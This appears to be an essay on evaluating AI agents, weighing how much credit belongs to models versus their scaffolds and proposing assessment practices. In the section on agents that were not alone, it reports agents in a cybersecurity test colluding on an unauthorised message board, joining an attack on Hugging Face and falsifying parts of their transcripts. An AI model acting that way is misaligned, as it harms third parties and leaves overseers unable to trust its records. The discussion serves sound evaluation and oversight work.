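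TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although Astra's figure came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard scaffold. When both used the Standard scaffold, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a large improvement in the model.

Dividing the whole rise between the new model and the new scaffold would require a fourth score, for Sol in the Provider Adapter on the same games. OpenAI's 38.3% can't serve as that score because it comes from the public games. NVIDIA makes a similar comparison when it credits its own scaffold with raising Claude Opus 5 from 30% to 100%. The 100% is a score on the public games, while the 30% is the official score listed in ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

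### Notes the model made itself

People designed the memory system in both of ARC Prize's scaffolds, but Astra produced most of what was stored there. In the Standard scaffold, it took notes in its own shorthand. In one game it wrote "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" to record that the player was at position (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west. In a third scaffold, which let it run code, Astra wrote a route-finding program for a maze with guards, and later added one program for combat and another to predict where patrols would go.

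An agent's memory file can contain both discoveries the agent made while playing a game and strategies an engineer wrote beforehand. Removing the memory would lower the agent's score, but the whole loss shouldn't be credited to the scaffold, because much of what the agent lost would be its own discoveries. We can distinguish these discoveries from the engineer's strategies by starting with an empty file and a game that the designers have never seen. Any useful facts about the game in the file at the end must then come from the model's play.

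In *Continual Harness*, Karten takes this idea further with a scaffold in which the model starts without hand-made tools for the game and writes and revises its own prompt, skills and memories. General scaffolds like this still need a capable model. Huxiu, a Chinese technology outlet, reports in *YC最新判断：Harness比模型更重要* (2026) that one scaffold, Prime, scored 95.5% on the public games with Claude Opus 5 and 25.7% with a model called Terra. If Prime had contained the solutions, Terra should have done much better.

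People deserve some credit even for the notes that a model writes itself. OpenAI trains its models with retained reasoning and summaries, the same setup it recommended for the benchmark, so Astra's skill at using them is partly the trainers' work. Developers also build ideas from scaffolds into models. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which researchers first obtained with outside prompts and OpenAI later built into its o1 model. After such a change, experimenters credit the model with an ability that they would earlier have credited to the scaffold.

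### The effort stored in a tool

Overmann and Wynn describe something similar over a much longer period, in which objects such as writing systems result from many generations' work. Because these objects store knowledge, later users only have to learn how to use them, not invent them again. In Mesopotamia, it took about 1,500 years, and enough scribes to run a state bureaucracy, to turn simple signs into a script that could express language fluently. The early scribes could not have known where their work would lead, and people who use the result rarely notice how much work went into it.

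On this account, it is normal for an agent to rely on other people's effort. A child gets credit for working out a sum even though someone else invented the numerals. Answers that a parent writes on the child's sleeve also store someone else's effort, but they help with only one exam, whereas numerals help with any sum. ARC Prize's two current scaffolds are more like numerals in this respect, and the scaffold that replays human moves is like the answers on the sleeve.

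The account is less useful for working out each contributor's share of the credit. We can't rerun Mesopotamian history without the scribes to see what a modern reader would lose. With an agent we can at least remove the scaffold, but the remaining model still depends on earlier people's effort because it learned from text they wrote.

### A disputed discovery

A scientific finding shows why the designers' share of the credit can matter outside benchmarks. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced that Claude agents, "with only high-level direction from our scientists", had found an enzyme system with features reminiscent of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing. About 950 agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours. The enzyme system's function was still unknown at the time of the announcement.

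The biologist Mario Rodríguez Mestre questioned this account. *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (Irish Times, 2026, reprinted from the New York Times) reports that a team at the University of Copenhagen had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched it. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team couldn't see them. *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, CNN, 2026) adds that Mestre did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had played a larger part in guiding the search than Anthropic suggested.

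We can't divide the credit by examining the enzyme, because it would look the same however much help the agents had. "High-level direction" could mean telling them to look for anything unusual in viral DNA, or naming a family of enzymes and the kind of repeats to look for beside them. The second instruction would contain a good part of the discovery. People may also have contributed earlier, since Anthropic describes a single team whose work includes training Claude in biology.

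Who found the enzymes first is a separate question. If the Copenhagen team did, it deserves priority even if the agents worked entirely alone. An independent rediscovery would still be good evidence of what the agents can do, but that evidence would be much weaker if people had steered the search towards the answer.

Anthropic could test how much the direction mattered by giving new agents the same databases with the original instructions, with vaguer ones, and with none beyond a request to find something new. If the agents found the enzymes about as often in all three cases, the instructions added little. If they succeeded only with the original wording, the scientists who wrote it would have a strong claim to part of the credit. The test would need the version of Claude that made the discovery, because later versions may have learned about it in training.

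## Where does the comparison with stone tools fail?

Anthropic could repeat its agents' enzyme search with vaguer instructions, but nobody can repeat the making of an ancient handaxe with a different teacher. Unlike a knapper, a model has no living body and doesn't learn from practice while it is in use, and its scaffold may propose actions of its own. The lack of a body matters mainly to theories of the mind, while the other differences affect what a test result means.

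### Practice changes the knapper

Overmann and Wynn describe metaplasticity, a process in which brains and material culture change each other on several timescales. A child takes years to learn to read, a script takes generations to develop, and over evolutionary time the use of objects may lead to new brain structures. The idea combines two claims: handling things changes people's brains, and people with changed brains make different things, which then affect the next generation.

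Hecht, Gutman and colleagues (2014) tested the claim about brains in *Acquisition of Paleolithic toolmaking abilities involves structural remodeling to inferior frontoparietal regions*. They followed six archaeology students through two years of training in several ancient knapping techniques, scanning their brains at the start, after about ten months and after about 21 months. They measured fractional anisotropy, or how strongly water in the brain moves along one direction instead of spreading evenly. Bundles of nerve fibres channel the water, so a change in this measure suggests a change in the bundles.

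Between the first two scans the students trained for an average of 120 hours, and the measure rose in three places along the pathways between the parietal and frontal lobes. They then trained for only 47 hours before the last scan, and the measure fell in nearly the same places. It didn't change in a pathway between visual areas, which the researchers had no reason to think knapping would affect. The measure rose more in students who trained for longer (r = 0.58) and in those who improved more at hitting a target (r = 0.62), where r = 1 is a perfect correlation.

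The study had only six students and no untrained group. The correlation with training hours comes from twelve changes, two for each student, and combines a period of heavy training with a period of light training. Anything else that differed between those periods could explain part of the correlation. On average, the students' aim did not improve significantly over the study.

A larger study had a less clear result. In *Neuroplasticity enables bio-cultural feedback in Paleolithic stone-tool making* (2023), Hecht, Pargeter and colleagues gave 17 people about 80 hours of training in making handaxes and scanned 16 untrained people at the same intervals. Fractional anisotropy didn't change across the trained group. The researchers then tried a finer analysis that separates crossing fibres, and found a change in a pathway between the right parietal and frontal lobes, in much the same region as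 before. This result needs repeating, because they turned to the finer analysis after the first showed no change, and only 13 people in each group stayed until the last scan. Knapping practice probably changes the brain, but it is unclear by how much.

Most of that change came in the second half of the course, after the trainees' scores had levelled off, so it does not simply measure skill. Trainees with more than ten years' experience in crafts such as carpentry made better handaxes at their first attempt and showed more change later. Hecht and colleagues suggest that learning one skill makes the next easier to learn, though they accept that people with an aptitude for such work may be more likely to take up crafts.

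Knappers also need good judgement. Stout, Hecht and colleagues (2015), in *Cognitive Demands of Lower Paleolithic Toolmaking*, asked trained people to judge planned actions on half-finished tools. Those who were better at judging whether an action was a good strategy were also more successful at making Acheulean tools, but not Oldowan ones.

Unlike a knapper, who keeps this judgement for the next stone, the repair agent's model keeps nothing from one repair to the next except what is in its notes file.

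### Models that practise before release

The best reply is that models do practise with tools, but before anyone uses the models. In *OpenForgeRL* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a model attempts tasks in a real scaffold such as Codex, while a program between the two records every prompt and reply. Another program grades each attempt, and training then adjusts the model's weights to make the replies from the better attempts more likely. The researchers gave a small open model 892 example runs by a stronger model and then had it practise on 343 tasks. On one benchmark, the share of tasks it solved in all three attempts rose from 14.3% to 31.7%.

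Companies train their commercial models in a similar way. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) states that the Laguna programming models practise in the same scaffold that customers use. OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) announced the company's first model trained to work through compaction, the shortening of long conversations.

These statements are good evidence that such training happens, but they don't show how far it ties a model to one scaffold. Bai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, measured this by training one copy of a model in a single scaffold and another copy across 18. They made the scaffolds by varying five components: the instructions, the tools, the form of the tools' output, the handling of the context window and the order of work. One variation gave the tools meaningless names and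 added tools that did nothing. The table shows the percentage scores on a set of general office and computer tasks.

| Training | Original scaffold | New combinations of components | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | not reported | 34.8 | 37.6 |
| One scaffold | 59.8 | 48.1 | 46.0 |
| 18 scaffolds | 59.6 | 58.6 | 49.6 |

Training in one scaffold helped in the others too, but the model scored almost 12 points lower when the components changed and almost 14 points lower in Claude Code. The copy trained across 18 scaffolds lost only one point with the new combinations, but it had the advantage of having practised with every component. In Claude Code, which was new to both copies, the one trained across 18 scaffolds led by only 3.6 points. On another benchmark, training in one scaffold slightly lowered the same model's score in Claude Code, from 51.5% with no extra training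 to 50.3%, although a difference this small could be chance.

Parry and colleagues' expert knappers kept the energy of a blow constant when the weight of the hammerstone changed. Training across many scaffolds is meant to produce the same flexibility in models, but they can lack it. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) warns that a model may come to depend on the order in which its training scaffold arranges the conversation, or on that scaffold's cues for when to review its work and when to stop. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) recommends practice in many small scaffolds for much the same reason. An assessor can check for this dependence by rearranging the prompt without changing its information, since a lower score would show that the model had learned the layout as well as the task.

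Scaffolds can also change through use, which would supply the other half of metaplasticity. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026), a program repeatedly revised a scaffold using 45 command-line tasks. The researchers chose the version that scored best on ten more tasks and tested it on another 34. Three models averaged 63.2% both before and after the revisions, so the changes seem to have suited only the tasks used to make them. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) tries to avoid this by drawing each batch of practice tasks from five benchmarks.

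All this is closest to metaplasticity across generations, with engineers building scaffolds for one version of a model and then training the next version in them. The difference remains within one working life, because a knapper's brain changes through knapping, whether or not anyone intends it, while a model's weights change only when a developer trains it. Those changes to the weights also don't fade with disuse, whereas the changes in the students' brains seem to have faded when they practised less.

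Because a model's weights stay fixed, an assessor can test the same model again a year later. The assessor also needs to know which scaffolds the developer used in training, because a score in a familiar scaffold may overstate what the model can do in a new one. This may have happened with Claude Opus 4.5 on *AgencyBench*.

### A stone doesn't suggest the next blow

A scaffold can contain a second model that writes the plan, reviews the work or suggests a different repair, whereas a stone core can break in unexpected ways but can't suggest where to strike.

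Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo argue that generative AI goes beyond what material engagement theory can describe. In Malafouris's account of pottery, the form of the pot develops where the potter's hands meet the clay, and only the potter acts with a purpose. With generative AI, they write, "clay is starting to shape itself by anticipating our movements", so new form comes from both the person and the program.

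They call the program's output "purpose-structured" but don't credit the program with purposes of its own. Their example is a city's road signs, which are arranged to prevent crashes although no sign understands crashes. A program that had learned from enough traffic data could arrange new signs equally well without needing to care about safety.

They use the word "midtention" for cases in which a person accepts a program's contributions as part of their own intentional work and still feels like the work's author. They compare this to a speaker searching for a word to describe a philosopher's prose. A colleague suggests "abstruse", and the speaker adopts the word and finishes the sentence.

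Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo write about people who use AI, not AI that uses tools, so midtention doesn't easily apply here. It requires someone with intentions who can adopt the suggestion. If the repair agent's model follows a plan from a second model, neither model has intentions of its own on their view. But the point that a product can have two active sources still applies, because it depends only on what each source contributes.

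A defender of the comparison can reply that toolmakers also had active partners, namely other people. The students in the 2014 study by Hecht and colleagues learned from an expert knapper who instructed, coached and demonstrated. If a teacher points to the right spot before every blow, the finished handaxe is poor evidence of the pupil's judgement. A second model is more like this teacher than a hammerstone. The reply is a good one, but it keeps the comparison with toolmaking only by comparing scaffolds to teachers instead of stone tools.

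Suppose a model repairs 50 of 100 programs by itself and 80 when a stronger model reviews its work. If the reviewer's comments include corrected code, many of the 30 extra repairs may be the reviewer's work. The assessor could repeat the test with a reviewer that can answer only "right" or "wrong". If the score stays near 80, the model mainly needed feedback on whether its repairs were right. If it falls back towards 50, the model probably needed the reviewer's corrections.

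Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo also distinguish partners who exchange finished pieces of work from those who contribute to each other's work word by word or movement by movement. This distinction helps an assessor decide what to record. When a reviewer comments only on finished repairs, the assessor can tell fairly easily from the log who proposed what. If a second model rewrites every prompt before the first one reads it, the assessor needs to keep both versions of each prompt.

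### A living body with something at stake

Many enactivists hold that only living, self-maintaining beings can think. On their view, a model doesn't think, so it is a mistake to ask whether a notes file extends its thinking.

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, make a detailed case that language models are not even agents in the full sense. They set three conditions:

- **Individuality.** The system produces or sustains itself as something distinct from its surroundings.
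- **Normativity.** Things go well or badly for it by standards that arise from its own need to keep going.
- **Interactional asymmetry.** The system, not its surroundings, is the source of what it does.

A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. It builds its own membrane, sugar is good for it because sugar keeps this process going, and it moves itself. People also meet them at a higher level, because their habits sustain an identity, such as being a philosopher, which gives them further standards to live up to.

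A language model does not meet the condition of individuality because people build it and keep it running. It does not meet normativity because its training goals come from outside and nothing is at stake for it when it fails. It partly meets the third condition. A bare model only responds to prompts, but a model in an agent also reads its own earlier replies, so it can steer its later behaviour to some extent. Barandiaran and Almendros compare the bare model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on written notes and instructions to pursue his goals. But he, like Otto, was a living person with his own concerns before he wrote anything down.

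Functionalists would reply that a mind doesn't have to be alive. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that some functionalist views make it hard to deny that language models are agents. The two sides disagree about what a mind is, and neither position depends on how many programs a model can repair.

The denial therefore makes little difference to an estimate of ability. A model that fails two of the three conditions can repair an invoicing program, which a bacterium can't do even though it meets all three. Barandiaran and Almendros also warned against ignoring what language models can do merely because they lack minds, and left open whether such systems could behave as if they were agents. In software repair they now clearly can, since Claude Opus 5.5 solved more than 90% of the larger set of tasks in Liu and Han's tests.

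One of their claims is that a language model never realises it has made a mistake unless something prompts it to look. An assessor can test this by leaving an error in the agent's earlier work and seeing whether the agent corrects it without being told. In the repair agent, failing tests prompt the model to look.

An assessor can also use Malafouris's method without accepting the theory of the mind behind it. Malafouris follows Hutchins in holding that researchers should choose the boundary of a system according to what they want to explain, rather than in advance. The boundary should not cut the connections that explain it. An assessor who wants to know why the repair agent proposed the same bad change again can therefore trace the note from the file to the prompt and from the prompt to the next edit, whether or not the model has a mind.

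Malafouris argues that things matter to thinking because people learn to think by handling them. A model has no body that learns in this way, so the method suggests where to look but gives no reason to expect any particular tool to improve a model. Even the full theory would not help an assessor much in measuring ability, because Malafouris describes the pottery argument as a claim about "cognitive ecology", the relations between people and their surroundings, and not about cognitive capacity.

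The comparison also fails because the repair agent has no built-in standard of success. A hominin with a blunt flake can't cut the meat and may go hungry. Nothing bad happens to the agent if customers lose their refunds, so people have to decide what counts as failure and write tests for it. If the tests leave out refunds, a repair that breaks refunds will pass. Someone who borrows only the method can't conclude from it that the notes file is part of a mind, or that deleting the file harms anyone.

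### Taking the agent apart

As Hecht and colleagues put it, "our ancestors' tools persist in the archaeological record, their brains do not", so researchers have to study modern knappers instead. The 2014 study gives two reasons for doing this. Humans and other living primates use broadly similar brain systems to handle tools, so early hominins probably did too. Modern brains are also already well adapted to tool use, so if knapping changes them, it should have changed ancient brains at least as much.

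The argument from similar brain systems is fairly strong, since it would be surprising if the hominins in between had been entirely different. The argument from adaptation is weaker because it depends on the assumption that ancient brains could change as readily as modern ones. The ability to learn from practice may itself have increased during human evolution, in which case the modern results would exaggerate the effect of practice on early toolmakers.

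Researchers can study an AI agent directly, so they don't need a substitute for the maker, such as a modern knapper. Engineers can put the same model in a different scaffold within minutes, remove one tool at a time, and log every prompt, reply and tool call. They can also start every test from the same point, because a model with fixed weights keeps nothing from an earlier test if they clear its files. A knapper who has tried one hammerstone brings that experience to the next.

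The assessor can make two copies of an agent halfway through a task and change the note about rounding in only one. The assessor can then run each copy several times, to allow for randomness in the model's replies, and measure how the note affects the repair. The same experiment with stone tools would require two identical knappers with identical half-flaked cores.

This lets us test whether one part of an AI agent can work without another. Writing about pottery, Malafouris claims that "There is no agent apart from the action" and that it hardly makes sense to ask what a potter or clay is in isolation. We can't check this claim for early toolmakers by giving the same maker a different stone. But moving a model to another scaffold, as in the CORE-Bench tests, shows that the model can work without the first scaffold, though not whether that scaffold was part of its thinking.

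Testing every combination can still be expensive. Bai and colleagues had five components with three versions each, which makes 3⁵ = 243 possible scaffolds. To choose a smaller set for training, they required every pair of versions from any two components to appear equally often. Two components have 3 × 3 = 9 such pairs, so the number of scaffolds must be a multiple of nine. A result from statistics also requires at least

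1 + 5 × (3 − 1) = 11

scaffolds, so the smallest possible set has 18. An assessor could use the same set to estimate the average effect of each component, provided that the components' effects roughly add up. If they interact strongly, 18 scaffolds are too few to separate all the effects.

Assessors can't fully take an agent apart. A model can't run a tool without a scaffold, so in practice they compare one scaffold with another. A log may show that a note was in the prompt but not that it influenced the reply. Outside assessors may also be unable to see a commercial model's private reasoning or to use an old version after the company withdraws it.

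The effects of training are the hardest to separate. Taking a model out of Claude Code doesn't remove what it learned there. To measure the effect of that training, researchers need versions of the model that were trained differently, such as the two that Bai and colleagues compared. Only the developer can make such versions of a closed commercial model.

### What survives of the comparison

The comparison gives no support to the idea that a model and its scaffold are one inseparable thinker. Four more modest points survive, and none of them requires the model to have a mind:

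- Each action changes the material for the next one, whether that is a core or a half-repaired program, so a complete plan need not exist at the start.
- A finished product is better evidence of what the maker and equipment can do together than of what the maker could do with other equipment.
- Skill can become tied to familiar equipment, although a knapper acquires it through use and a model through training.
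- How much of the surroundings to include in a study depends on what the researcher wants to explain.

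## What should an assessment test and report?

Assessors usually test an agent to inform a decision, and that decision determines how much of the agent to include in the test. Someone choosing between two models should run both in the same scaffold. Someone worried about a dangerous ability should try several strong scaffolds and report the best result. Someone approving a product should test exactly what customers will use.

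Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, write what a test covers as

S = (M, H, E, U).

S is the whole configured system, M is the model, and H is the scaffold, or harness. E is the environment, which includes what the agent can observe, what it can do and the results of its actions. U is the user or institution that delegates the task and authorizes the agent to do it. For the software-repair agent, H includes the code runner, the notes file and the rules for putting notes into the prompt. E is the invoicing program with its tests and data, and U is the company that wants its invoices corrected.

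A change in E or U can make a harmless failure harmful. If the agent edits a copy of the program, the company can discard a bad repair, but if it edits the live program, customers may lose their refunds. Zhu and Cai deliberately leave those customers out of U because the customers never delegated anything to the agent. An assessor who asked only whether the company was satisfied would therefore miss the customers' losses.

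Zhu and Cai justify this unit with engineering results, such as an experiment in which different commands and feedback changed what a coding agent could do. Malafouris's advice to draw the boundary according to the question leads to the same unit.

### Comparing models

The following invented scores extend the earlier example of two models attempting 100 repairs. The reviewer is a second model that comments on each repair.

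| | Plain loop | With notes file | With notes file and reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 45 | 60 | 66 |
| Model B | 50 | 54 | 72 |

To compare two models, the assessor picks one scaffold before seeing any results, gives both models the same limits on time and steps, and runs each several times. The result applies only to that scaffold.

Zhang and colleagues accept this design but also recommend a grid that varies both the model and the scaffold. The smallest useful grid has two of each. The first two columns of the table form such a grid, and the order of the models differs between them. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, three pairs of models and three pairs of scaffolds gave nine chances for the order to change, and it changed in six. But three of those changes depend on a lead of half a point, which is one repair in 200 attempts. Anyone reporting a change in order should therefore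 give the size of the lead under each scaffold.

Any fixed scaffold will suit some models better than others, but the assessor can at least avoid a scaffold that only one of the developers used in training. As in other experiments, the aim is to hold everything constant except what the assessor wants to compare.

### Looking for dangerous abilities

An agent that can find faults to repair them may also be able to find faults that let an intruder in. Suppose an assessor plants 40 security faults in practice programs and asks model A to find them. It finds 8 in the plain loop, 13 with the notes file, and 19 with both the notes file and the reviewer. The assessor should report 19 and describe the scaffold that produced it. The average, about 13, would understate the risk, because an intruder would use the best scaffold available.

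An intruder could also use all three scaffolds. If the model finds partly different faults with each one, it might find 23 in total, and the assessor should report that figure too. Even 23 is only a lower bound on the model's ability, just as a handaxe gives only a lower bound on its maker's ability.

Taking the highest of several scores introduces an upward error. Suppose all three scaffolds were equally good and found half of the 40 faults on average. The standard error of each score would be

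√(0.5 × 0.5/40) ≈ 0.079,

or about 8 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the best of the three scores would on average be nearly 7 points above the true rate. This errs on the side of caution when the question is danger. An assessor who also wants an accurate figure can run the winning scaffold again on new faults.

The reasoning behind this procedure is older than the idea of the extended mind. It relies on the distinction between competence, an underlying ability, and performance, what someone does on a particular occasion. Van Duijn and colleagues cite the linguist Noam Chomsky's 1965 work for this distinction, and give the example of a child who fails a test only because of how the question is worded.

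### Approving a product

To decide on approval, the assessor needs to test the exact version of the model and scaffold that customers will have, with the same tools, permissions, limits and starting notes. The assessor also needs to look closely at the failures. Suppose the repair agent fixes 60 faults out of 100. In 38 of the other cases it reports that it couldn't find a repair, and in 2 it reports success but has broken refunds. The company can probably accept the 38, but the 2 might be enough reason to refuse approval.

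Rare harms take many runs to rule out. If the true rate of harmful repairs is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So at 95% confidence, 100 runs without a harmful repair can't rule out a rate of just under 3%, and ruling out a rate of 1% takes about 300 such runs.

Zhu and Cai distinguish an agent's skill at choosing actions, the range of actions it can take, and assurance, meaning how reliably people can authorise, check and undo what it does. They found better evidence of progress in the first two than in assurance. For example, giving the repair agent access to the live customer database would extend its range without making it any safer. Zhu and Cai also warn against treating a button that lets a person take over as proof of control. An approver could test for control by having the company's own staff try to stop a bad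 repair halfway.

The same rule applies to ordinary products. A car maker tests the car with its brakes fitted and doesn't have to decide whether the brakes are part of the engine.

### Students with the internet

Schools have faced a similar choice of what to test. Heersmink and Knight (2018), in *Distributed learning*, describe high-school examinations in Denmark that let students use most of the internet, but not sites where they could contact each other. Denmark piloted this format and then extended it. In mathematics, students can look up formulas and check their results on calculation websites, but they still have to know which formula to look for.

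Heersmink and Knight distinguish such exams from those in which a tool is only a temporary crutch. They also describe exams that take a tool away, which they compare to knocking down a bridge to see how people try to cross. Similarly, the repair agent's 45 repairs without notes show how the model performs after losing a tool it was using. It might perform differently in a scaffold designed to work without notes.

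In *Distributed Learning and Isolated Testing*, Fawns and O'Shea (2018) called for assessments that encourage students to use networks and technologies, and that test both understanding and the ability to work as part of a larger system.

Heersmink and Knight take the extended mind as given and argue that current exams focus too much on unaided brains. This is the clearest case of 4E thinking leading to a recommendation about assessment. But they describe the Danish exams as a natural extension of earlier ones that supplied material on CD-ROM, and open-book exams and calculators were already familiar. They also accept that schools have to decide which abilities they value, and a school may want pupils to do mental arithmetic even if a calculator could become part of their thinking. So even for supporters of the extended view, which tools to allow depends on the purpose of the exam.

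### Agents that were not alone

The Danish exams block contact between students because a grade would otherwise describe a group's work. In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test in which each agent was supposed to work in isolation. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, investigated what happened. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents had shared an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR concluded that the agents reached milestones they could not have reached alone, often because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others.

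Testing one agent by itself could not have revealed this. A company that plans to run many agents at once should also test them together, and report which services they share and whether one agent can affect another's work.

Contact between agents also undermines statistical inferences from their results. For instance, the earlier inference from fifty failures holds only if the attempts are independent. When agents share what they learn, their attempts are closer to one long attempt by a group. One agent's success may then depend on the others' discoveries, so it is weak evidence of how often an isolated agent would succeed.

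Logs may not be enough to detect such contact. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, so assessors need records that the agents can't alter. METR's figures are approximate, because its data missed a small part of the activity and there was so much material that it relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents for the analysis. But the data included more than 70,000 messages and files from the board, which leaves little doubt that the agents were working together.

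A researcher with 4E sympathies might well have suggested testing the group. Heersmink and Knight describe a study that treated a whole biology laboratory, including its researchers and instruments, as one learning system. Ordinary experimenters also try to keep participants apart because they know participants can influence each other. OpenAI had intended to do the same, but the separation failed.

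### What to report about memory

A score for an agent with external memory is hard to interpret without knowing what the memory contained at the start, whether it persisted between tasks, and how the agent scored without it.

Suppose the repair agent's 60 successes came from 100 faults in the same program, and it kept its notes throughout. It might have fixed 24 of the first 50 faults and 36 of the last 50. A company with a new program should then expect a success rate nearer 48% at first, while one that had used the agent for months might see 72%. The assessor should report the results in the order the faults were attempted, and repeat the test with the faults shuffled in case the later ones were easier. If the assessor clears the notes after every task, the score applies only to an agent starting without notes. If an engineer wrote notes for the agent beforehand, the report should include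 them.

An assessment should report the run without memory, which gave 45 repairs in the earlier example and is a control like the maze without a path. It should also report the run with another program's notes.

Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026), in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, suggest further ways to disturb an agent's memory, which include planting a fact that contradicts a later one, putting more steps between a fact and its use, and extending the task beyond the context window. They propose reporting separate scores for memory, tools, planning, control flow and the agent's monitoring of its own work. For example, two repair agents might each fix 60 faults, while one forgets early warnings and the other keeps repeating a failed tool call. Upreti and colleagues expect such differences to predict how agents will fail in use, which is plausible but not yet tested. Their measures draw on psychology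 and earlier computer models of the mind, and leave open whether the agent understands anything.

The 4E literature suggests one test that an assessor might otherwise overlook. Heersmink and Knight point out that a personal notebook, unlike a tourist map, isn't interchangeable with another. A company that upgrades its model but keeps the old notes is assuming that the new model can use them as well as the old one did. This may be wrong if the old model wrote in its own shorthand. The assessor can test this by running the new model with the inherited notes, and again with notes it has written itself about the same program. An engineer could have thought of this test without any philosophy.

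### Publishing the scaffold

Zhang and colleagues want every benchmark entry for an agent to include a "Harness Card", a description of its scaffold under seven headings. A card for the imaginary repair agent might look like this:

| Heading | Entry for the repair agent |
|---|---|
| Execution | An isolated computer, with at most 200 steps and two hours per repair |
| Tools | A code runner that returns full error messages |
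| Context | Cuts the early conversation when the window is full; the notes file starts empty and persists between repairs |
| Scheduling | One model in a loop, with two retries after a failed tool call |
| Observability | Logs of every prompt, reply and tool call |
| Verification | Runs the program's tests after every edit |
| Governance | Edits only a copy; an employee approves each repair |

The case for making such cards compulsory is that published scores often come from different scaffolds. Zhang and colleagues report that xAI's Grok 4 scored 58.6% on SWE-bench Verified in SWE-agent and 72–75% in xAI's own scaffold. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of tasks, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other in a standard scaffold. One of them, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 9.5 points higher in Claude Code. Anyone who compared that score with the other models' scores in the standard scaffold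 would greatly overestimate Opus 4.5's lead.

Many recent comparisons found much smaller effects, but companies still need to disclose which scaffold they used. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether it made a large or a small difference.

A card won't stop a company from trying twenty scaffolds and publishing only the best score. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that disclosure alone may not prevent this selection. So the company should also report on the card how many scaffolds it tried and whether it chose one before seeing the results.

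Zhang and colleagues base this proposal on control theory, so it doesn't come from 4E thinking either. They treat the scaffold as the controller that feeds results back to the model. They want reviewers to ask about the scaffold as routinely as they ask about a model's other settings.

### Official practice in late 2026

The EU's AI Act distinguishes models from systems. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which reproduces the Act's definitions, describes a general-purpose model as one that can perform a wide range of tasks and that developers can build into many systems. The Act's *Recital 97 Precise definition of individual AI systems* says that a model is an essential part of an AI system but needs further components, such as a user interface, to become one. In these terms, the repair agent is a system and the network inside it is a model.

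The distinction between models and systems determines which duties apply, but not what to test, because we can see what a model can do only when it runs inside some system. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that developers of the most advanced models can follow to comply with the Act. The chapter applies to models, not systems, but its signatories agree that risk assessments should take into account the software around a model and the computing power available to it.

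The elicitation terms in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) come close to the procedure for dangerous abilities. Signatories promise to use state-of-the-art methods, such as adapting the scaffold and tools, to reduce the risk of underestimating a model's abilities. Their elicitation must at least match the skill of the people likely to misuse the model, and it must match the model's expected use, including equivalent scaffolding or tools.

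In the glossary, the meaning of "model" depends on the purpose. In risk assessments, it generally covers all the versions that together create the risk, including those with different tools, but in comparisons between models it means a single version.

Signatories to the Code must include in their reports to the EU's AI Office the system prompt, an account of how they elicited the model's abilities, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. But the Code's appendix on testing doesn't mention what an agent's memory held at the start of a test. It also doesn't explicitly call for testing many agents together, although the Code lists collusion between AI models among the possible sources of risk. The message board incident is a good reason to add such a test.

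The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, disclose with what the Code requires. It records, for instance, flexible limits on the amount of text in cybersecurity tests and, in some tests related to weapons, scores based on whether the model succeeded at least once in five attempts. Both practices suit a search for dangerous abilities, but neither would be enough to show that a product works reliably.

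METR has also published a template for a developer's safety policy, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which draws mainly on the Code. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes 50% of the time. Zhu and Cai point out that many uses require a success rate well above 50%, and that the measure doesn't show how long anyone can safely leave an agent unattended. The time horizon is therefore better suited to tracking ability than to approving products.

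The UK's AI Security Institute has recruited experts from leading laboratories, but the lead drafters of the European chapter noted in 2025 that the institute had no regulation to enforce. It would therefore need developers' cooperation to access a private scaffold or an unreleased model.

### Cost, secrecy and later improvements

Testing several scaffolds costs more than testing one. If a repair attempt costs $3, running 100 tasks three times costs $900 in one scaffold and $4,500 in five. Engineers also have to build and adjust each scaffold, and their time can cost far more. Studying groups of agents can be more expensive still. METR used about $400,000 of computing credit, which OpenAI provided free, to investigate the message board incident.

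Signatories of the Code can run lighter tests between full assessments. They can also skip some requirements for a model that is similar to one already judged safe, provided it scores no higher on relevant benchmarks. Interaction effects make this exemption risky. Model A scores below model B in the plain loop but above it with the notes file. If the benchmark measured a dangerous skill and B had been judged safe, comparing them only in the plain loop could wrongly exempt A. Other conditions in the Code might prevent this, but running the benchmark in a second, stronger scaffold would be a more direct safeguard.

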